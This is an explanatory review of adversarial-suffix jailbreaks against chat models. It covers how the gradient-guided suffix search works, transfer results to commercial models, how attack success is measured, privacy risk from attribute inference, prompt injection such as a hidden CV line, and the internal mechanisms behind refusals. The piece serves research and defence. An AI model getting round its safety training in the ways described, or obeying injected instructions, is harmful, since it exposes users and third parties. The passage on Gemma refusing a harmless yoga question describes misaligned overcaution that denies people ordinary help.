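# Adversarial suffixes, chat-model refusals and the inference of personal attributes

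## Refusals, suffixes and requests to infer personal attributes

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, found by automated search, that makes a chat model less likely to refuse a request when added to the end of it. Researchers have mostly tried such suffixes on requests for harmful instructions. But people also ask chat models for attribute inference, which means deducing a fact such as a stranger's age, home city or income from something the stranger wrote or photographed that doesn't state it. Models sometimes refuse these requests, and a suffix might get them to answer. Whether that makes much difference to anyone's privacy depends on how often models refuse without a suffix and how accurate their guesses are when they answer.

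### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, define as small meaningful units: words, parts of words or characters. To produce a reply, the model takes all the text so far, including the user's request, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds of this. No round includes a separate step that checks the request against a list of forbidden topics. (Companies often put filters around a model that do something like this, but those are a different safeguard.)

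The software does not have to pick the most likely token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often. The same request can therefore produce different replies.

Chat models learn to refuse requests during training, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of internet text, and it picks up both abilities its developers want and some they don't. Developers then train it further on a much smaller set of model answers, and on human judgments about which of two replies is better. Safety fine-tuning, which is part of this later training, teaches the model, among other things, to decline some kinds of request. It makes the opening words of a refusal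 more probable after those requests. It does not reliably delete the underlying ability, and NIST warns that attackers may try to recover what the later training suppressed.

A refusal is therefore a learned tendency with measurable traces. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 91 harmful test requests at zero temperature and began 87 of those refusals with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". In all seven models tested, a simple formula applied to the model's internal state at the last token of the request predicted almost perfectly whether a refusal would follow. The model therefore leans toward refusing or complying before it writes anything, and its first few tokens express much of that decision. At a very high temperature, 43% of replies to normally refused requests departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half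 of these no longer matched any known refusal opening, while the rest still refused but with different wording.

Even at ordinary settings, a chat model may refuse a harmful request in one run and answer it in another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. He used no jailbreak and varied only the temperature and the random seed, the number that initializes the random draws, in 20 combinations. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests were refused in some runs and partly or fully answered in others. The rest got the same decision every time. Decisions varied more when the harm was debatable. They changed often for requests for copyrighted text, but rarely for requests about self-harm. A request to guess a stranger's city from a harmless remark seems closer to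 the debatable cases.

Asking repeatedly may also get a model to answer a harmful request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. It answered none of them when asked once. When asked each one 100 times, it gave at least one reply that an evaluating model counted as harmful help for half the requests. A person who read the replies put the figure at about 42%. The researchers suggest that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. They call this a hypothesis because repeated sampling also produces incoherent replies that can fool an evaluator.

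### Suffixes, hand-written jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, using meaningful text such as a role-play, and a human reader can usually see the trick. A program finds an adversarial suffix by repeatedly altering a string of tokens and keeping the changes that make an agreeable reply more likely. The result often looks like gibberish. *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Carnegie Mellon University's press account of the 2023 work that made the method well known, emphasizes this shift from manual engineering to automatic search.

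A universal suffix works on many requests. A suffix transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. Transfer matters because the most direct searches for suffixes need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and gradients (calculations showing how small changes to the input would alter the output). Outsiders normally have only black-box access to a commercial chatbot, meaning they can send requests and read the replies.

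Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although the two are often grouped together. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that line because it receives both the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's data as tokens to continue, and has no built-in way to tell them apart. The victim is the recruiter using the model, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one trying to get round the developer's training.

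These terms are not always used this way. NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, where the user overrides the instructions of the application's developer. "Suffix" describes a string's origin and position, whereas "jailbreak" and "injection" describe its use. A search could in principle produce strings for either purpose, but the suffixes discussed here are jailbreaks.

### What attribute inference is

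*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) contains an example that has become standard. The researchers wrote a comment, made to resemble real ones on online forums, in which someone complains about a nasty intersection on their commute where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. The comment names no place, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, deduced that the commuter lived in Melbourne, because the hook turn (a right turn made from the left-hand side of the road) is particularly associated with that city.

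Anyone could look up where drivers make hook turns. The model supplied the connection between that general knowledge and the commuter, which the commuter had not disclosed.

Inferring personal attributes differs from extracting memorised data, in which someone gets a model to repeat personal data from its training set. Extraction can reach only people whose data went into training, whereas inference, as Staab and colleagues point out, works on any text that someone gives the model, including a comment posted this morning. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between reproducing training examples and deriving a sensitive attribute from the current input. The distinction also affects what a jailbreak can release. A memorised telephone number is already in the model, though the model may attach it to the wrong person, while an inferred home city is a guess that the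 model makes only when it responds to the prompt.

Context leakage is a separate issue, in which a model reveals confidential data from its current input, such as a customer record that a company has supplied to its chatbot. The model doesn't have to deduce anything because the fact is explicitly in the record.

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorts these cases by whether the model acts as a data store that regurgitates training text, an agent that passes on information it was given, an inference engine, or a search engine that gathers scattered public facts about one person. It also reports that, of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, 48.4% concerned leakage of training data and 5.8% attribute inference.

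In the older literature, Smith and colleagues use "attribute inference" for attacks that deduce sensitive aspects of a model's training data, which is closer to extraction. Results reported under that name in two papers can therefore measure different things.

Inferring an attribute is also different from naming a person. Melbourne has around five million inhabitants, so knowing that the commuter lives there leaves them anonymous. However, Staab and colleagues cite earlier work by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showing that a few facts together, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to single out half the US population. Finding a name then requires matching those facts against other records, and a wrong inference at any stage can point to the wrong person.

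### When a suffix adds to the risk

A suffix makes the privacy risk worse only if the model would have refused the request without it, the suffix removes the refusal, and the model then infers the attribute correctly. The hook-turn example doesn't meet the first condition, because GPT-4 answered it without a suffix.

Removing refusals adds more correct inferences when the model refuses more often. As a hypothetical example, suppose people make 1,000 requests to infer an attribute, and the model is right 80% of the time whenever it answers. If it refuses 3% of the requests, it answers 970 and gets 776 right. With no refusals, it would get 800 right, a gain of 24. If it refuses 54%, it answers 460 and gets 368 right, so removing every refusal would add 432 correct answers.

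With *N* requests, a refusal rate *r* and an accuracy *a*, the model makes *N*(1 − *r*)*a* correct inferences with refusals and *Na* without them. The difference is *Nra*, so even a suffix that works perfectly adds little to the existing exposure when models rarely refuse.

The calculation assumes that the refused cases are no harder than the rest, which may not hold, because models do not refuse at random. Staab and colleagues noticed that many refusals by Google's PaLM 2 models were for comments about sensitive topics such as domestic violence, and may have come from a safety filter with another purpose. Such comments could contain more or fewer clues than average. If accuracy on the refused cases were 50% instead of 80%, the gain in the second example would drop from 432 to 270. If the suffix also removed only half of the refusals, the gain would drop to 135.

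The suffix might also lower accuracy, because it adds a string of junk to the model's input. The arithmetic holds only if accuracy stays the same. If a suffix on every request ended all refusals by the model that refuses 3% of requests, but lowered its accuracy from 80% to 75%, the model would make 750 correct inferences per 1,000 requests, 26 fewer than with no suffix.

It is unclear what "would have refused" means for a model that might answer on another try. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put 160 unaltered test requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with plenty of randomness, and got at least one reply that counted as a success for 83% of them, though many of the requests were fairly mild. A fair test of a suffix has to compare it with the plain request asked the same number of times, so that successes due to repetition are not attributed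 to the suffix.

### Refusal rates and attack success rates

Studies of these questions report a refusal rate, which is the share of requests that a model declines, and an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the study's own test counts as successful. A 30% refusal rate does not imply a 70% attack success rate, because a response can be useless without being a refusal.

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that studies usually count each request as one attempt, and that many call a request a success if any one of several replies passes. They examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and a suffix search scored 31%. The first method drew 392 replies per request and submitted the most promising one, while the suffix search drew only one. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹²,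 or about 98%. The two scores therefore measure different things, and the gap between them cannot show which method is better.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues ran one suffix method against Llama 2 and judged the outcome in three ways. Its success rate was 34% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 4% with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 18% with a language model that graded how specific and convincing the replies were. None of the three tests is always the strictest, since their order changes from one attack to another. Requests translated into less widely used languages scored 96.0% on the phrase test across three models, but 2.7% with the grading model. The researchers read 50 replies chosen from one of these models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

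Even an agreed test makes mistakes, and the mistakes need not fall evenly. Write α for the true success rate. The rate a study should expect to measure is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards leniency on one system and towards severity on the other. They suspect that suffixes are especially prone to this trouble: a string that confuses the model may yield garbled replies, which some judges mistake for compliance.

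Attribute inference has one advantage here, since a guess about a known fact can be marked right or wrong. But a study using the hook-turn comment could still count any reply without an apology, or any reply that names a city, as a success. The wrong answer "Sydney" would pass both tests without revealing that the commuter lives in Melbourne.

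## Experiments that search for a suffix and try it on other models

The search for suffixes grew out of research on image recognition. A neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, can label photographs accurately but badly mislabel one that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) traces these "adversarial examples" to papers by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014. An altered picture that fools one network often fools another. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), lists cases where the second network had different training data or a different design, but none where it was built for a different task.

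Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that they could easily make pictures that several networks got wrong. But when they designed a picture to get one particular wrong label, such as "teapot" for a dog, other networks almost never gave that label. Designing the picture against several networks at once helped a good deal, and some of the resulting pictures fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose network the researchers couldn't inspect.

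A network in effect draws boundaries between its labels. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that the boundaries of different networks lie close together, which helps explain why a change that pushes a picture across one network's boundary often pushes it across another's. They also gave examples in which nothing transferred, so transfer was not guaranteed even for images.

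Text is harder to attack than images because a pixel can become 1% brighter, but a token can only be replaced with another token. Several methods dealt with this before chat models became popular. HotFlip (2017) used gradients to choose which piece of a text to replace. Wallace and colleagues (2019) used gradients to find "universal adversarial triggers", short strings that push a language model towards a chosen output whatever text comes with them. AutoPrompt (2020) built prompts for language models in a similar way. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted these ideas to chat models with safety training.

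Earlier automatic searches had mostly failed on chat models. Zou and colleagues suspect that researchers had text classifiers in mind, such as programs that label a review positive or negative. Fooling a classifier by adding junk text proves little, because the junk may have changed the correct label. Junk in a chat model's prompt doesn't matter as long as the request stays intact and the model answers it.

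### How the search works

The 2023 search looks for a suffix that makes the model agree to the request in the first few words of its reply. It doesn't target a whole harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and any particular one would suit only that request. Targeting the opening is often enough, because a model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to answer.

The program gives every candidate suffix a score. Call the request *x*, the suffix *s* and the tokens of the agreeable opening *y*₁ to *y*ₖ. The probability of the whole opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities,

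*p*(*y*₁…*y*ₖ | *x*, *s*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*, *s*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *s*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₖ | *x*, *s*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁)

and the score is

*L*(*s*) = −ln *p*(*y*₁…*y*ₖ | *x*, *s*).

A lower score means that agreement is more likely. The score is about 9.2 if the opening has a probability of 0.01%, and about 1.0 if the probability is 36%.

The program then tries to lower the score by changing one token at a time. There are too many possible changes to test them all. With a suffix of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 300,000 single swaps, and scoring each one means running the model again. With white-box access, the program can instead use one gradient calculation to roughly estimate the effect of every swap.

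The estimate can be very rough. Suppose the vocabulary has only four words (lamp, river, seven and green) and the suffix is one word, currently "lamp". The scores in this example are made up.

| Suffix | Score the gradient predicts | Score when tested |
|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | – | 5.0 |
| river | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| seven | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| green | 6.0 | 3.1 |

The program takes the two most promising words, "river" and "seven", and runs the model with each. "River" looked best but makes things worse. "Seven" is an improvement, so the program keeps it. It never tests "green", which would have been even better, because the gradient was misleading. On the next round it starts from "seven" and calculates a new gradient, which may point to "green".

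The gradient is an unreliable guide to swaps because it describes a very small step. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so it is possible to calculate the effect of a suffix that is 99% "lamp" and 1% "river". Nobody can type such a mixture, so a real swap has to replace one word entirely with the other, and the slope at the start need not hold for the whole distance. In the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023), a co-author of the 2023 paper, also says that the gradients are not trustworthy enough to choose a swap but are good enough to draw up a shortlist for testing.

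So far this gives a suffix for one request on one model. To get a universal suffix, the program adds up the scores over several requests *x*₁, *x*₂, … and several models *m*:

*L*_total(*s*) = Σₘ Σⱼ *L*ₘ(*s*; *x*ⱼ).

In a made-up example with two requests, suffix A gives a 90% chance of an agreeable opening on one and 0.1% on the other, while suffix B gives 30% on both. Suffix A has the higher average chance, but the program picks B because its scores add up to a lower total, about 2.4 against 7.0. The logarithm penalises a near-certain failure so heavily that an excellent result on the other request can't make up for it.

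Adding up a suffix's scores over several models has the same effect. A suffix that exploits an oddity of one model scores badly on the others, so the search tends towards suffixes that exploit weaknesses all the source models share. Only a test can show whether another model shares them. Researchers have since published many variants of the search, some much faster.

### The 2023 results

These results are historical, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have long since replaced the commercial models involved. Zou and colleagues wrote a test set, AdvBench, which includes 500 harmful requests, and counted a reply as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. They searched for suffixes mainly on Vicuna, a family of open-weight chat models whose makers had trained them on ChatGPT's replies.

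A single suffix, found using 25 requests, also worked on most new requests to the models used for the search. On the smaller Vicuna model, it worked on all 25 original requests and 98% of new ones. On Llama 2 7B, it worked on 88% of the original requests and 84% of new ones. AutoPrompt, with the same goal, did just as well on new requests to Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to a seemingly minor change. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and considers swaps only there, while their method considers swaps at every position.

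*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes the danger that a string found on an open-weight model may work unchanged on a company's closed one. Zou and colleagues found two suffixes using two Vicuna models, and a third using those models plus two Guanaco models, which are also open-weight. To test the suffixes on other models, they put 388 new requests to five commercial models. The table gives success rates in per cent.

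| Model | Request alone | Best of the three suffixes | Any string tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column counts a request as answered if any of the three suffixes, or a longer string made from them, got an answer. This is a fair measure of the danger from someone willing to try four strings, but not of how often a single suffix succeeds. The well-known figure of more than 80% for GPT-3.5 comes from this column, though the paper is not quite consistent about these numbers, and its text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked several replies to each request and counted a success if any of them answered it.

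Comparing a suffix with the request alone also leaves out the effect of a plain instruction to start the reply agreeably. That instruction, which requires no search, raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 8.0% to 13.1%. On Pythia-12B, an open-weight model, it worked nearly every time, so a suffix that transfers to Pythia has removed very little refusal.

Suffixes found using more source models sometimes worked better. The suffix from all four source models worked on 37.6% of requests to Claude 1, against 2.6% for the better of the two Vicuna suffixes. On GPT-4 it did slightly worse, at 29.1% against 34.5%. The comparison included only three suffixes, so either difference could be due more to the particular suffix than to the number of source models.

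The suffixes almost never worked on Claude 2. The researchers thought a filter in front of the chat interface might partly explain this, since the service sometimes returned nothing. Claude 2's figure is therefore hard to interpret, because the filter may have rejected requests that the model itself would have answered.

The paper's abstract described the suffixes as "highly transferable" in July 2023 and as "quite transferable" in the December 2023 revision. That December, Kolter demonstrated a suffix live on GPT-3.5. He warned the audience that it worked about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to attack, but the suffix worked on the first try.

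### A study that found little transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how widely the suffixes work across models. They ran three searches on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, then tried the resulting nine suffixes on 13 open-weight models. For each model, they reported the success rate with the suffix minus the success rate without it. They judged the replies with Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

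Some suffixes also worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Searching for suffixes directly on models of this kind didn't help much either. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B and vice versa, although the same company made both models.

Meade and colleagues noticed that developers had trained the resistant models with preference optimization, which uses judgments between pairs of replies, as well as fine-tuning on sample replies. Models that were only fine-tuned often looked safe. One of them, which the researchers made by training a base model on replies from Llama 2 7B and other conversations, gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of plain requests across five test sets. Yet a search found working suffixes for it within a few steps. The model had learned to refuse plain requests as Llama 2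 does, but had not gained its resistance to suffixes. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist a suffix.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, which was trained with preference optimization, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. It is therefore too early to conclude that preference optimization solves the problem.

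Another difficulty is that many of the study's searches on resistant models never produced a suffix that worked even on its source model. On Llama 2 13B, the suffixes raised the success rate by an average of only four percentage points on the requests used to find them. If a suffix doesn't work on its source model, its failure on other models doesn't show whether working suffixes transfer. The Vicuna suffixes are the better test, and their zeros on three resistant models are hard to attribute to a failed search.

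Against the 2023 paper, Meade and colleagues claim only that the search doesn't reliably find suffixes that work on most other models. They don't rule out transferable suffixes, and they later gave their paper the milder title *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Both sides ended up claiming less than they had at first. Researchers still need to explain why a suffix works on some models and not on others.

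### Similar training and similar representations

Zou and colleagues themselves noted that a suffix that works on Vicuna might also work on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's replies and so partly imitates it. They pointed out that attacks on image networks also transfer well between a network and its imitator, and they suggested building imitators of other commercial models to see whether the same thing happened.

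Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a version of that test on open-weight models. In three pairs of models from different companies, they trained one model to imitate the other's replies to harmless requests while keeping its own refusals of harmful ones. In each pair, suffixes that worked on the imitator after this training worked better on the imitated model than suffixes from the imitator before it. This is good evidence that imitation can cause transfer. It also means that the high 2023 rate for GPT-3.5 is a poor guide to models that Vicuna did not imitate.

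But imitation can't fully explain the transfer, because the 2023 suffixes also had some success on PaLM 2 and Claude 1. Kolter thinks the most likely cause is that developers pre-train their models on much the same internet text. He draws on an idea from image research, that networks learn patterns which mean nothing to people but help with prediction. If two models learn the same patterns from the same text, one string may affect both. He said that this was a hypothesis and that nobody knew the cause.

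Angell and colleagues approached the question by measuring how similarly two models represent text internally. They gave 20 open-weight models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. They then scored the overlap between two models' lists by dividing the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 that share 50 prompts would score 50/150, or about 0.33.

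The researchers then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, the most similar pairs always showed strong transfer, so a jailbreak that worked well on the first model was likely to work on the second. Less similar pairs varied, with some sharing many weaknesses and others few. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among larger models.

The correlation can't show whether shared representations or similar safety training cause the shared weaknesses, because very similar models often come from the same family, and models in a family usually have similar safety training. The imitation experiment separates these causes better, since the pairs came from different families and the training used only harmless replies from the model being imitated. The correlation is also limited because it rests on 33 kinds of jailbreak, such as role-play and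 translation, and not on suffixes alone.

*Snare* (2026) gave models from three families a modest amount of defensive fine-tuning. Suffixes found on the original model then almost never worked on the fine-tuned one, and suffixes found on the fine-tuned model almost never worked on the original. Two models can evidently share a design and nearly all of their training without being vulnerable to the same suffixes. However, this fine-tuning was meant to disrupt suffix searches, so an ordinary update might not have the same effect. In one test in *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence that shifts a model's internal representations blocked every suffix, which fits the idea of shared representations better than the *Snare* result does.

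Suffixes can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that suffixes from a small Llama 3.2 model worked on a small Qwen2.5 model more often than the reverse. Similarity between the models can't explain this alone, because it is the same in both directions. Ball and colleagues describe Llama as the more strongly safety-trained model, so the suffixes transferred more easily from the harder target to the easier one. The study also examined the models' internals and found that the strength of a suffix's effect on refusal mattered most for transfer.

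### Picking the best of many suffixes

Suffixes vary widely in strength, even when the same program finds them using the same model. In 2024, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reported that the best of 50 suffixes found using Llama 2 worked on 92% of harmful requests to that model, even though the search for each suffix had used only one request. The same batch contained suffixes that worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5. Each figure is for the suffix that worked best on that model, so it overstates how well a typical suffix works.

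An average suffix can have a very low success rate. Ball and colleagues ran an ordinary search on Llama 3.2 and paired each of 100 suffixes with 20 requests that the model did not answer without a suffix. Of the 2,000 pairings, 29 (1.45%) succeeded.

A made-up example shows how this could lead two studies of the same model to report very different results without either making a mistake. Suppose one suffix in 20 is strong and works on 90% of requests, while the rest work on 2%, so the average is 6.4%. A group that finds 50 suffixes has a 92% chance of having at least one strong one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and would then report a best result of 90%. A group that finds three has only a 14% chance of having a strong one, and would usually report an average of 2%.

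This probably explains much of why Meade and colleagues, who averaged three suffixes for each combination of source models, saw so much less transfer than the 2024 paper. It explains less of their disagreement with the 2023 paper, which had only three suffixes to choose from. The best result matters to an attacker who can try 50 suffixes on the target and see which one works, while the average matters to an attacker with one suffix and one attempt, and to anyone estimating how often a suffix copied from the internet will work.

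The evidence better supports the 2023 claim that one suffix can work on many requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 suffixes, each made for one request on a small Gemma model, and found that most also worked on other requests, though working on only 2% of the requests tested was enough to count. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes that worked on a fine-tuned model usually also worked on kinds of request not used in the search, including requests for hate speech.

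Ball and colleagues did the most thorough study of whether a suffix made for one request works on others, using 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for and succeeded on others. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. The particular suffix and the particular request mattered more, since many suffixes worked on some requests and almost none on others. If that holds more widely, a suffix found by searching on other kinds of requests could also work on a privacy request.

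### Judges and newer models

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide that a reply is harmful. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attacks in two ways. On a very small Qwen2.5 model, 93.3% of attacks succeeded if any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, but only 62.6% if GPT-4o had to judge the reply harmful. On a small Llama 3.2 model, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. These attacks were tested on the models used for the search, so transfer doesn't explain the gap, but a transfer study that relies on refusal phrases will tend to exaggerate success rates in the same way. Angell and colleagues say this happened in their experiments when they used weaker judges.

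A change of judge can't by itself explain the dispute over the 2023 paper. When Meade and colleagues used the original set-up, including a check for refusal phrases, their results on the open-weight models they re-tested were similar to the 2023 paper's. Their own experiments used a different judge, a different selection of requests and, above all, different target models. The zeros came from safety-trained models that the original researchers had mostly not tried.

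Newer models seem harder to attack, at least with the original kind of search. Tan and colleagues succeeded only 4.0% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, even with full access to its weights. They conclude that larger models resist better. That may be right, but their three models came from three companies and differed in much more than size. They also kept their searches short to save computing time. The kind of request mattered too, as the success rate on the same model was 12.3% for requests for harmful code.

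One of the cleanest transfer tests so far concerns prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems. It counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending an email, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was harmful. The gradient-based search succeeded in 24.1% of cases on a small Qwen3 model, but the strings it found on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5.

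GPT-5 was still vulnerable to other injections. When another language model wrote readable injections and revised them based on GPT-5's responses, about 5% succeeded, and four independent attempts were enough in about 30% of cases. Getting a model to obey a stranger's hidden instruction is also a different task from getting it to drop a refusal, and strings from a larger source model might have transferred better. Still, the strings transferred much less well than in 2023, when a researcher could expect a string from Vicuna to work on ChatGPT about half the time.

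## Studies of what a suffix changes inside a model

Researchers have offered three explanations of why a suffix can undo a chat model's refusal, even though it leaves the request unchanged and gives the model no reason to answer. First, safety fine-tuning may change little beyond the first few tokens of a reply. Second, refusal may depend largely on one pattern in the model's internal numbers, which the suffix weakens. Third, the suffix may displace the request's influence on the calculation that starts the reply. Some of the evidence is only correlational, but other experiments change something inside the model and record the effect, which is better evidence of a cause.

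A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. In every layer, a step called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's message to mark where the message ends and the reply begins. The model calculates the first token of its reply from the activations at the last template token, so that first token depends on the information attention has carried there.

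### How far into a reply safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety fine-tuning mostly affects how a reply begins, which they call shallow alignment. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base versions, which had only been pre-trained. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

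To see how much such openings matter, the researchers wrote them into the base models' replies and let the models continue. The base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it generated its own opening, but to only 2.1% when the reply started with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who say they can't do something seldom go on to do it.

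Training can make a model look safe while changing very little. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose training lowers the probability of the first token from 50% to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest at 80%. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 40% to 0.08%, but if anything puts the first token in place, the rest still has an 80% chance of following.

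Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern by taking a set of harmful answers and measuring, at each token, how much the safety-trained model's predictions differed from the base model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) ln [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for each possible next token *v*. Imagine that only two tokens are possible. If the safety-trained model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, *D* is about 1.15. If the figures are 50% and 50% against 45% and 55%, it is about 0.005. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

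That comparison is only correlational, but the researchers also ran an intervention. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully in 42% of cases. Supplying forty tokens raised this only to 57%, so most of the loss of protection came from the first five. An adversarial suffix may have the same effect less directly, since it is chosen to make the model likely to begin its answer agreeably.

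Qi and colleagues think that ordinary training has no way of teaching a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write sample replies don't start to help with a burglary and then refuse halfway through. When a model trains on judgments of its own replies, it almost never produces a harmful opening once it has learned to refuse, so training has almost no chance to penalise what would have come next.

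If shallow training is why suffixes work, deeper training should make them less effective. The researchers trained Llama 2 further on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The success rate of suffixes fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on requests from AdvBench, and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the 330 requests used earlier. Some of this improvement may simply come from more safety training, because about half of the refusal examples had no harmful beginning. The retrained model also resisted harmful openings much better than suffixes, with five harmful tokens now working only 2.8% of the time. If suffixes worked only by producing an agreeable opening, one might expect the two rates to fall together.

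Shallowness is also a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference optimization with a staged version in three models, measuring how much each reduced the likelihood of harmful text. Standard training still had some effect between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, averaging 3.3 on the study's scale, but staged training had a much larger effect, averaging 9.0.

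A model may also continue to detect harm well after it has stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when researchers reinserted the template tokens partway through a harmful reply, the activations at those tokens clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text. The distinction became clearer as the reply went on, though it was much weaker in the reply's own tokens. This finding is correlational, but it suggests that safety training fails to make models use information they already have.

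### One direction in the activations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the source of refusals in the activations themselves. They ran each model on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless).

The result is called the refusal direction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction lies along the first number. Removing it from a request with activations (6, 3) leaves (0, 3). The second number, which might relate to the topic or the language, stays the same.

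The researchers calculated a difference for each template token and layer, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. They did this for 13 open-weight chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Removing that direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, while adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

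These experiments changed the activations but not the request, so they are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals. The direction's meaning is less clear, and Arditi and colleagues say it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

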